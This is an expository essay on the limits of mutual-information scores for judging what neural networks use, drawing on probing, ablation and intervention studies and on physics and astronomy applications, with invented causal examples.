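Mutual information also does not distinguish useful properties from arbitrary ones. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) describes a control in which researchers give each word a random label and train a probe to predict it. Any layer from which one can recover the word carries complete information about its label. In one comparison that Truong cites, probes were 97.5% accurate on a real linguistic property and 91.9% accurate on random labels. The total information needed to describe both the probe and the labels differed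 much more, at 85 kilobits for the real property and 470 kilobits for the random labels. The real property was far easier to extract, and ease of extraction may be closer to what later layers need.

### Removing a property and watching the output

A more direct test is to remove the information from the layer and see whether the network's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, edited the activations to remove the directions the probe relied on, and repeated both steps until linear probes did no better than guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

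The table shows last-layer results for a version of the task where the model could see the word it had to predict. Without any removal, accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
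| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not make the predictions worse. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09, though six properties are too few to establish a general pattern.

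Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When they hid the words to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from one layer at a time, the middle layers mattered most. Information in a layer can therefore be left over from an earlier step, so a test on one layer can't show that the network never uses it.

A serious weakness of the removal method is that it took out hundreds of directions for some properties, which can damage unrelated information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With the original method, accuracy was lower after removing random directions (4.9%) than after removing information about the 45 parts of speech (14.6%), so the test could no longer show that the model used that information.

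Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction for each class. Accuracy fell to 65.4% when they removed the directions for the 45 parts of speech, but stayed at 93.9% when they removed random directions instead. BERT's predictions seem to depend on parts of speech, but much less than the original figures suggest. They did not have the data to repeat the phrase-boundary test, but that finding is less vulnerable to the same criticism because removing too much would normally create an effect rather than hide one.

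### Where a behaviour is visible and where it can be changed

More recent work on larger language models finds a similar mismatch. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a 9-billion-parameter model that they had instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time, to see which features a linear probe relied on to predict whether a statement is true. They also ranked the features by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each one.

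Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing shared features changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features. Some gap is expected because the shared features were selected partly for their effect on the answer, so the low overlap is the more informative result.

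Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, looked for the components of a language model responsible for toxic text. They decoded the activations at six kinds of location in each layer into predicted words and counted how often toxic words appeared. They then subtracted a "toxicity direction" from the activations at each kind of location and measured how toxic the model's text was.

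In a model with 8 billion parameters, toxicity was least visible in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, but changing those outputs reduced toxic text the most. Toxicity was highly visible in the inputs to the same blocks, but changing them made the text more toxic. The rank correlation between visibility and the effectiveness of intervening was −0.43, which could easily arise by chance if it compares only the six kinds of location. The evidence therefore shows that the most visible location need not be the best place to intervene, but not that visibility and effectiveness are generally opposed.

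*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related result for a network that solves mazes. The network has two internal states, and both contained information about the whole path. However, replacing one state with its counterpart from another run transferred that run's path more strongly than replacing the other state did.

### Relay information

Another approach is to count only the information that a layer passes on. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, divide the hidden units into a group H_R and the remaining units H_0. Let Y be the correct class and Ŷ the network's prediction. The relay information of H_R is

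I(Y;Ŷ;H_R|H_0) = I(Y;Ŷ|H_0) − I(Y;Ŷ|H_0,H_R)

This is the information shared by the class, the prediction and the group, once the other units are known. A unit whose output weight is zero adds nothing to the prediction, so the measure doesn't count the information it carries.

Hintze and Adami tested the method on handwritten digits, using networks with 20 hidden units. As a control, they built a network by joining ten small ones, each with two hidden units and trained to recognise one digit. They therefore knew which units should relay information about each digit, and the method identified them correctly, apart from some noise. In an ordinary network trained on all ten digits, the units were not divided by digit in this way, and many were redundant.

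Testing every group of units would take about a million calculations, whereas removing the least informative unit at each step took 210. Fewer than 0.9% of the possible groups had more relay information than the group of the same size found this way.

They then disabled groups of units and measured the effect on each network's performance. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in this effect for the control network and at least 45% for the ordinary one. Relay information is a useful guide to which units matter, but a weaker one when the task is spread across many units.

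In a deterministic network, H_0 and H_R together determine the prediction, so the formula's second term is zero if we use exact activations. The first term will usually be zero too, because even one tanh unit normally has a different activation for every image, and that activation alone determines the prediction. Every group that leaves out at least one unit would then have no relay information. Hintze and Adami get useful values because they sort each unit's activations into two bins, so their results depend on that choice.

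The other problem, which leave-one-out scores share, is redundancy. Two units that always have the same value both have zero relay information, even if the prediction depends entirely on one of them.

Relay information ranks hidden units, but we can adapt it to inputs by replacing the class Y with X_i and using the whole layer. Since the layer determines the prediction, I(X_i;Ŷ;H) = I(X_i;Ŷ) − I(X_i;Ŷ|H) = I(X_i;Ŷ). The information about an input that reaches the output is therefore the mutual information between the input and the output, which we can measure without hidden activations. This gives the correct score of 0 for X_3 in the opening example, but it also gives 0 for XOR inputs and 0.531 bits for the unused temperature input in the kiosk network.

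Neuroscientists have a similar idea. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (2017) defines "intersection information" as the part of the information about a stimulus in brain activity that also informs the animal's choice. It cannot exceed the total information about the stimulus in that activity, so the difference between the two indicates how much the animal does not use in its behaviour.

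### Ablating units in order of information

If information indicates importance, removing the least informative units first should do little damage. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) tested this in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They ranked units by I(H_j;Y), the information each carries about the correct class, then set the units' activations to zero cumulatively and recorded how the classification error changed. They removed units cumulatively because removing a single unit from a redundant network often has no visible effect.

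When all the units in a digit classifier were ranked together, the less informative units were not less important. Removing the least informative units did more damage than removing random ones, especially in networks trained with dropout. Ranking each layer separately gave the expected result in networks of ReLU units, where removing the least informative units did less damage than random removal and removing the most informative did more.

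The two results are compatible because units in deeper layers tend to be more informative about the class but also more redundant. Ranking units across the whole network removes those in the first layer first, and later layers depend on them. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

Within a layer, the results were less clear for sigmoid units and for networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. In one layer of a network that classified colour photographs, many informative units were dispensable. The 100 most informative units were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify.

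These experiments rank units by their information about Y, so they don't test a ranking of inputs by I(X_i;H). But they give a reason not to compare information scores between layers. Adding up an input's single-unit scores over a whole network would mix early units, which may be essential, with later ones that largely repeat one another.

### What a score near zero shows

The method is easier to defend when scores are low. If I(X_i;H) is exactly zero, the layer's activations have the same distribution whatever the value of X_i. A feed-forward network computes everything after the layer from those activations, so by the data processing inequality, the later layers and the output share no information with X_i alone either. Ravichander and colleagues likewise note that a negative probing result can mean more than a positive one.

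This holds only if H covers every path to the output, including the values of any connections that bypass the layer. A low score for one unit, or for one position in a language model, shows much less.

A model may be able to use information that a probe fails to detect, so Elazar and colleagues go too far when they say that the model cannot use the information if a probe does no better than chance. A linear probe can miss information that is present in a nonlinear form. Even if the true score is zero, the output may still depend on X_i jointly with other inputs, as with XOR. To rule out joint dependence, we would need a leave-one-out score of zero on data in which X_i still varies when the other inputs are fixed.

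An input with a low score can also noticeably affect the network's predictions. If a yes/no input is evenly split and scores 0.01 bits, the network could still predict "yes" for 56% of cases in which the input is on and 44% of cases in which it is off. A rare input has a low score whatever its effect. For example, a warning light that is on in one case out of 1,000 has an entropy of 0.011 bits, so it can't score higher than that, even if the network always changes its prediction when the light is on. Comparing each score with the input's entropy, as well as with zero, makes the score easier to interpret.

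This defence also requires an accurate estimate of the mutual information or an upper bound on it, because a lower bound close to zero is compatible with any true value. Wide bins can hide small differences in activation that later layers amplify.

High information scores are still useful for choosing which inputs to test. Despite their counterexamples, Venkatesh and colleagues found that, in networks using both artificial and real data, removing connections with larger flows of information about a protected attribute reduced bias in the output more than removing connections with smaller flows. Together with the results for relay information and for units within a layer, this suggests that information and use are often correlated in trained networks. Testing is still needed to establish whether a network uses a particular input.

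### Two checks on a ranking

The first check is the comparison with random weights already suggested for bin sweeps, which is worth making with any estimator. Anyone who publishes a ranking of inputs by I(X_i;H) should:

1. Create at least ten networks with the same structure and with random weights, drawn in the same way as the trained network's starting weights.
2. Run the same data through each one and estimate the scores with the same method.
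3. Report the average untrained score of each input and how much it varies, next to the trained score.

Untrained networks often have small activations, so if the estimates depend on scale, each layer's activations should first be rescaled to the same spread. If part of the network was trained earlier, as the word vectors were in Ravichander and colleagues' study, running one baseline that keeps that part and another that randomises it shows which stage of training the information came from.

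Subtracting the untrained scores from the trained ones can be misleading. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy input already had at least 0.86 bits before training, so its score could rise by at most 0.14 bits. Subtraction would lower its ranking, even though the network's task was to output that input. The baseline shows whether training is needed to explain a score, not whether the network uses the input.

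The second check tests directly whether the network uses an input, by changing that input's value, running the data through the whole network again, and recording how much the output changes. It covers each input near the top of the ranking and a few near the bottom. Changes in the output are a better measure than changes in accuracy, because accuracy stays the same when altering an input corrects one error and causes another.

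When a value is replaced to test whether the network uses it, the result depends on the replacement. Hintze and Adami point out that forcing a unit to 1 has no effect if it is already always 1, while forcing it to −1 may have a large effect. Similarly, setting rainfall to zero changes nothing on dry days. Shuffling an input's values among the cases avoids relying on a single replacement, but it can create unrealistic combinations when inputs are correlated.

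Inputs that may duplicate one another should be changed both separately and together, since the network may still work without either one but not without both. If the check instead removes information from the hidden layer, it needs a control that removes the same number of random directions, as in the experiments on BERT. An input that scores highly but fails this check may still be worth reporting as one that the layer represents but the network's output does not depend on in these data.

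## Correlated inputs, causes and physical conclusions

An input can pass both of these checks and still have no influence on the real outcome the network is predicting. Changing the input's value in the data file changes the prediction, but changing the real quantity it describes may not change the outcome.

### A marker that outranks the cause

In an invented example, a bacterium is present in a village well in half of all weeks, and people fall ill in exactly those weeks. C denotes its presence. A laboratory test, X_1, measures C with a 20% error rate. The bacterium produces a harmless pigment that clouds the water. Cloudiness, X_2, matches C in 95% of weeks, and its errors are independent of the test's. A network predicts illness from X_1 and X_2 using a single hidden unit, H = X_2.

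The unit copies cloudiness, so I(X_2;H) is 1 bit. The test and the cloudiness disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens in 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23% of weeks. Knowing the test result therefore leaves 0.778 bits of uncertainty about H, and I(X_1;H) is 0.222 bits, even though the unit does not use the test result. Ranking the inputs by mutual information thus places a harmless pigment above the measurement of the cause.

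The network has learned the most accurate rule, which is to follow cloudiness and disregard the test, because cloudiness is right 19 times out of 23 when the two inputs disagree. The ranking also describes the network correctly, since flipping X_2 always changes the prediction and flipping X_1 never does. Leave-one-out scores remove the part of the test's score that comes from correlation (they are 0 bits for the test and 0.78 for cloudiness), but they still rank cloudiness first. It would be a mistake, however, to expect fewer people to fall ill after removing the pigment from the water.

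The ranking also depends on how accurately people measure each quantity. If a better laboratory cut the test's error rate to 2%, the most accurate rule would be to follow the test. A network that followed this rule would give the test a score of 1 bit and cloudiness a score of 0.64 bits, although nothing in the well had changed.

More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal what causes what. Suppose that in a second village the cloudiness is silt, which enters the well in half of all weeks and feeds the bacterium, so that C matches X_2 in 95% of weeks. Every combination of C, X_1 and X_2 is exactly as common as in the first village, so the same network would work equally well and have the same scores. But filtering the water would cut illness from 50% of weeks to 5% in the second village and make no difference in the first.

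### Particle collisions

Scientists who use mutual information to interpret a network usually already know a good deal about the system they are studying, so their conclusions may come partly from that knowledge and not only from the scores.

Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, trained networks to pick out collisions that produce stops, hypothetical heavy partners of the top quark, from a background of mostly top quarks. They simulated all the collisions, about ten million for the first network. The 19 inputs included the directions and momenta of two leptons (electrons or muons) and the missing momentum carried away by invisible particles.

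Roxlo and Reece compared the hidden units with m_T2, a variable that physicists had designed for such searches. Calculating m_T2 means considering every way of dividing the missing momentum between two invisible particles. They divided each mutual information value by the square root of the product of the two entropies, so that 1 means each variable determines the other. One unit in the second hidden layer scored 0.31 with m_T2 and 0.13 with missing momentum, one of the network's inputs.

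The unit does not necessarily calculate m_T2. Roxlo and Reece replaced one input at a time with a value from another collision and recorded the average change in the unit's activation. Replacing any one of five inputs changed the activation by between 0.11 and 0.41 standard deviations, and the next largest change was only 0.02. A simple weighted sum of these five inputs described the unit fairly well. The unit responds strongly when the missing momentum is large and both leptons point away from it, and m_T2 tends to be high in the same collisions.

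A unit's similarity to m_T2, the physicists' variable, was also a poor guide to its role in the network. The dominant unit in the fifth layer had a lower score with m_T2 (0.20) than the second-layer unit did, but a higher score with the network's final output (0.36, compared with 0.20 for the second-layer unit).

The physical conclusion, based on simulated collisions and the formula for m_T2, is that a much simpler rule captures much of the power of m_T2. In the simulated top-quark background, requiring both leptons to point away from the missing momentum greatly reduces the missing momentum, while for heavy stops the requirement has little effect. According to the formula, such events have a high m_T2 because at least one part of the missing momentum is large and points away from the leptons, however one divides it. The argument does not depend on mutual information, which mainly helped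 to choose which units to examine.

For stops only slightly heavier than the top quark, Roxlo and Reece searched for inputs that strongly activate the network's output. One pattern they found was new to them, and it also appeared in the simulated collisions. But the output was also strongly activated by collisions with both leptons on the same side and at right angles to the missing momentum, where stops were not especially common in the simulated data. They suggest that the network may be using subtler correlations that they had not identified. This mismatch is a reason not to treat whatever a network has learned as physics, though it doesn't contradict an information score, because they found it by studying the inputs that activate the output.

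### Stellar spectra

In *Machines Learn to Infer Stellar Parameters* (2020), Sedaghat, Romaniello and colleagues trained an autoencoder on about 270,000 spectra from HARPS, an instrument astronomers use to look for planets around other stars. The network received no information about the stars' physical properties. The researchers then compared its 128 hidden variables with properties from astronomical catalogues, using one spectrum per target so that frequently observed stars would not dominate. They looked for variables that stood out across many bin sizes.

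One hidden variable stood out for the star's speed towards or away from the Earth. Another, number 85, stood out for both temperature and surface gravity. Sedaghat and colleagues plotted temperature against gravity and found that the two were strongly correlated among these stars, most of which are on the main sequence (the long phase in which a star burns hydrogen in its core). Variable 85 followed temperature closely and gravity more loosely, so they concluded that it mainly represents temperature rather than a combination of the two.

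That is the more natural reading, but the two separate scores can't establish it. A better test would be to measure the conditional mutual information between the variable and gravity given temperature. Another would be to include many giant stars, which can be as cool as small main-sequence stars but have much lower surface gravity.

No hidden variable stood out for metallicity or for airmass, the amount of the Earth's atmosphere the starlight crossed. Both affect a spectrum, but Sedaghat and colleagues explained their absence by the limits of the data. The stars covered only a limited range of metallicity, and astronomers usually observe a star when its airmass is lowest. HARPS also records few of the wavelengths at which the atmosphere absorbs most. A quantity with a known physical effect can therefore have a low score because it barely varies in the data.

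The researchers also changed hidden variables by hand and examined the spectra the network generated. Raising one variable made the spectral lines broader and shallower, as faster rotation would. Another affected only the coolest stars and appeared to be linked to their luminosity. These experiments show directly what the second half of the network does with each variable. But the link to rotation depends on astronomers' knowledge of how rotation broadens spectral lines, because the experiments changed the network's variables and not the rotation of real stars.

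Even the variables the network learns depend on how often astronomers observe each star. One star, Alpha Centauri B, accounted for about 20,000 of the spectra. When Sedaghat and colleagues trained the network without correcting for such imbalances, they again found variables for temperature and speed but could no longer find one specific to the coolest stars.

### The growth of dark matter haloes

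Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles*, trained the halo network whose scores Piras and colleagues later re-estimated. The network uses a three-dimensional map of the density around a halo to predict how the halo's density changes with distance from its centre. The scores showed that one of the network's three hidden variables described the overall density, another the shape of the inner region, and the third the region beyond the halo's conventional boundary. Changing the variables one at a time gave consistent results.

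They concluded that the network had discovered the "splashback" feature, which marks where infalling particles reach the farthest point of their first orbit. The scores show only that one variable carries information about density in the outer region. The connection with orbits comes from existing theory, since the network's input described each halo at a single moment and didn't include how its particles were moving.

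The later paper *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks* (Lucie-Smith, Peiris and Pontzen, 2024) compared the hidden variables with each halo's growth history, which the researchers reconstructed from 91 snapshots of the simulation and had not given to the network. The inner-shape variable carried the most information about what fraction of its present mass the halo had roughly 8 billion years ago. The outer-shape variable carried information about how fast the halo had grown over the past 5 billion years, which is about how long matter takes to cross a halo.

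A network can carry information about a halo's growth without being given it, because growth leaves traces in the halo's present density, which the hidden variables summarise. By the data processing inequality, these variables can't carry more information about the past than the density map does. Lucie-Smith and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between growth and density at two distances from the centre, without using the network. The density near the centre was related to early growth, and the density near the boundary to later growth. This part of the physical finding therefore doesn't need the network, whose main contribution was to reduce the whole profile to three numbers.

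The researchers go further and say that a halo's history "determines" its present profile. Today's density can't affect past growth, but the halo's surroundings, for example, could influence both its growth and its present profile, and mutual information can't rule this out.

A simulation could test the causal claim by altering a halo's initial conditions so that it grows differently. Lucie-Smith and colleagues cite controlled experiments of this kind when they discuss how concentrated haloes are towards their centres. For the outer region, their evidence is mutual information combined with an established theory of how matter falls into haloes. I find the claim plausible, but mainly because of the theory.

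The same division applies to *A deep learning model for the density profiles of subhaloes in IllustrisTNG* (Lucie-Smith, Despali and Springel, 2024), which studies smaller haloes inside larger ones. One of the model's three hidden variables is sensitive to the mass a subhalo has lost since it fell into its host. The simulation records the lost mass, and tidal physics explains how the loss changes the subhalo's outer region.

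### No extra information, but a physical effect

The clearest example of an information result and an intervention supporting different conclusions is in *Deep learning insights into non-universality in the halo mass function* (Guo, Lucie-Smith and colleagues, 2024). The halo mass function gives the number of haloes of each mass in a universe. The paper investigates whether this function depends separately on the power spectrum, which describes how strong the variations in density are at each scale, and the growth history, which describes how fast those variations grew.

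Guo and colleagues trained one network on the power spectrum alone and another on the power spectrum and the growth history, using data for 100,000 combinations of seven cosmological parameters. The target mass functions came from Aemulus, a fast approximation fitted to full simulations. Both networks reproduced them to within about 0.25%. Adding the growth history did not improve accuracy, so the team concluded that it carries no additional information about the mass function once the power spectrum is known.

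But as they recount, two earlier groups simulated universes with the same power spectrum and different growth histories, and obtained different mass functions. One study calculated the initial power spectrum with matter making up 30.7% of the universe's energy, and the growth histories with values from 14.8% to 100%.

Both results can be correct. In Guo and colleagues' data, the same parameters produce both the power spectrum and the growth history, so the power spectrum already contains all the information about growth that matters for the prediction. The earlier simulations broke this link by design. Guo and colleagues see no conflict and say that growth can play a physical role. The finding of "no additional information" does not mean that growth has no effect.

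A second difference comes from the range of the data. Earlier simulations with extreme power spectra showed that the slope of the spectrum slightly affects how far the mass function departs from a standard "universal" formula. Guo and colleagues found no significant role for the slope among universes compatible with current observations. An effect can be real but too small to matter within the observed range, so whether to include more extreme cases depends on the ranking's purpose.

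The study also shows how conditional mutual information can separate overlapping explanations. One of the three hidden variables shared almost no information with the mass function by itself, because the other two had much larger effects, but it did carry information once those two were known. It was also the most informative of the three about departures from the universal formula, which are never larger than about 2%. Another variable carried up to 4.6 nats of information about the mass function but less than 0.25 nats about these departures, so the ranking of the hidden variables depends on which of the two is being explained.

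To interpret each variable, Guo and colleagues looked for physical quantities that accounted for all of its information about the departures. The density of matter was enough for one variable. The variable with the most information about the departures required both the recent growth of structure and the effective number of neutrino types. This test is more informative than showing that a variable and a quantity are related, because it reveals whether any of the variable's information remains unexplained. It still can't identify a cause, since any other quantity with the same information would also pass.

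None of these physics and astronomy studies ranks a network's inputs by I(X_i;H) and then changes the physical quantities behind them, which would be the direct test.

### Setting the network's inputs by hand

Effective information is a measure based on intervention. One sets the inputs to independent values spread evenly over a chosen range, rather than taking them from the data, and measures the mutual information between those values and the resulting activations. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel applied this idea to the layers of neural networks in 2020.

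If we set the two inputs of the well network to independent coin flips, the test's score falls from 0.222 bits to 0, while cloudiness still scores 1 bit. The kiosk network's unused temperature input would also score 0 instead of 0.531 bits. The rare warning light could score up to 1 bit instead of 0.011, because the intervention switches it on half the time. Two XOR inputs would still score 0 bits individually, so they would have to be scored as a pair.

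This requires choosing a range for each input and having a working copy of the network, since recorded activations are not enough. Continuous inputs to a deterministic network still need bins or noise to keep the values finite. As with shuffling, correlated inputs can end up in unrealistic combinations, and the network may respond strangely to these.

Effective information can therefore help show what a network uses. But the intervention changes only the numbers that enter the network, so the scores would be the same in both villages.

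### Setting the real quantities by hand

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, define a measure for interventions in the world. The causal information gain of Y for X is

S(Y) − Σ p′(x) S(Y|do(X=x))

where do(X=x) means setting X to x by hand, and p′(x) is how often one plans to choose that value. The formula gives the average drop in uncertainty about Y when someone sets X instead of observing it.

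In one example, an ice-cream shop's sales depend on the weather and on advertising. The number of people wearing shorts also depends on the weather. Mutual information ranks shorts above advertising, because shorts share 0.56 bits with sales and advertising shares 0.41 bits. The causal information gain is 0 bits for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising, so it correctly identifies advertising as the one the shop could use to change its sales.

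Causal information gain can also distinguish the two villages. Changing the cloudiness of the water has a gain of 0 bits about illness in the first village and 0.71 bits in the second, although every score based on observation is the same in both. The test result has a gain of 0 in both villages, because changing the reported result doesn't remove bacteria.

We had to know how each village's well works to calculate these values. In a real case, this knowledge has to come from an experiment or a causal model, which specifies what influences what. Simoes and colleagues point out that researchers might estimate the gain from observational data if the causal model is known, but the data alone would not be enough. The user also has to choose p′, and the current definition covers only discrete variables.

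A positive gain means that X affects Y, but X can also affect Y when the gain is zero. Suppose that 10% of patients recover from a disease and nobody has yet taken a new drug that would raise this to 90%. The uncertainty about a patient's recovery is 0.469 bits with or without the drug, so the gain is zero. If the drug raised recovery only to 50%, giving it to everyone would increase the uncertainty to 1 bit, so the gain would be negative.

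A randomised trial can avoid this problem. If half the patients receive the first drug at random, the mutual information between treatment and recovery is 0.531 bits. Raskutti and colleagues prove that dependence and causation coincide in a randomised experiment if the assignment is unrelated to how each patient would respond, the recorded outcome is the one the assigned treatment produces, and every treatment of interest occurs in the experiment. Observational data do not guarantee the first condition, and its failure makes a marker look like a cause.

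### Which kind of irrelevance?

Raskutti and colleagues define importance by stating when an input is unimportant, which also lets us describe the first village precisely. The table shows the results for both inputs under each definition.

| Question | Test, X_1 | Cloudiness, X_2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much information does it share with illness? | 0.28 bits | 0.71 bits |
| How much does it add once the other input is known? | 0.06 bits | 0.49 bits |
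| Does the network's output depend on it? | No | Yes |
| How much accuracy does the best rule lose without it? | None | 15 percentage points |
| Would changing it alter who falls ill? | No | No |
| I(X_i;H), for comparison | 0.22 bits | 1 bit |

In the second village, only one entry would differ: changing the cloudiness would alter who falls ill. The other entries don't depend on which way the causal arrow points. (The fourth row also depends on how one judges predictions. The test doesn't improve a yes/no forecast, but it would improve a forecast that gave probabilities, because it adds 0.06 bits.)

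Experiments can also be misread. Raskutti and colleagues show this with studies in which biologists reduce the activity of one gene at a time and record how all the other genes respond. Interfering with a cell can change its gene activity whichever gene the biologists target, so a model can appear to predict the results well because it has learned to tell disturbed cells from undisturbed ones. Its predictions then carry no information about which gene was targeted. Comparing the effects of targeting different genes, and not only disturbed cells with untouched ones, exposes the problem.

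Researchers also have to decide whether indirect effects count. If gene A affects gene B only by changing gene C, A would have no importance for B under a measure of direct effects, which keeps C fixed. Someone looking for a drug target that acts on B directly would therefore rule A out, but it would still matter to someone looking for any way to alter B.
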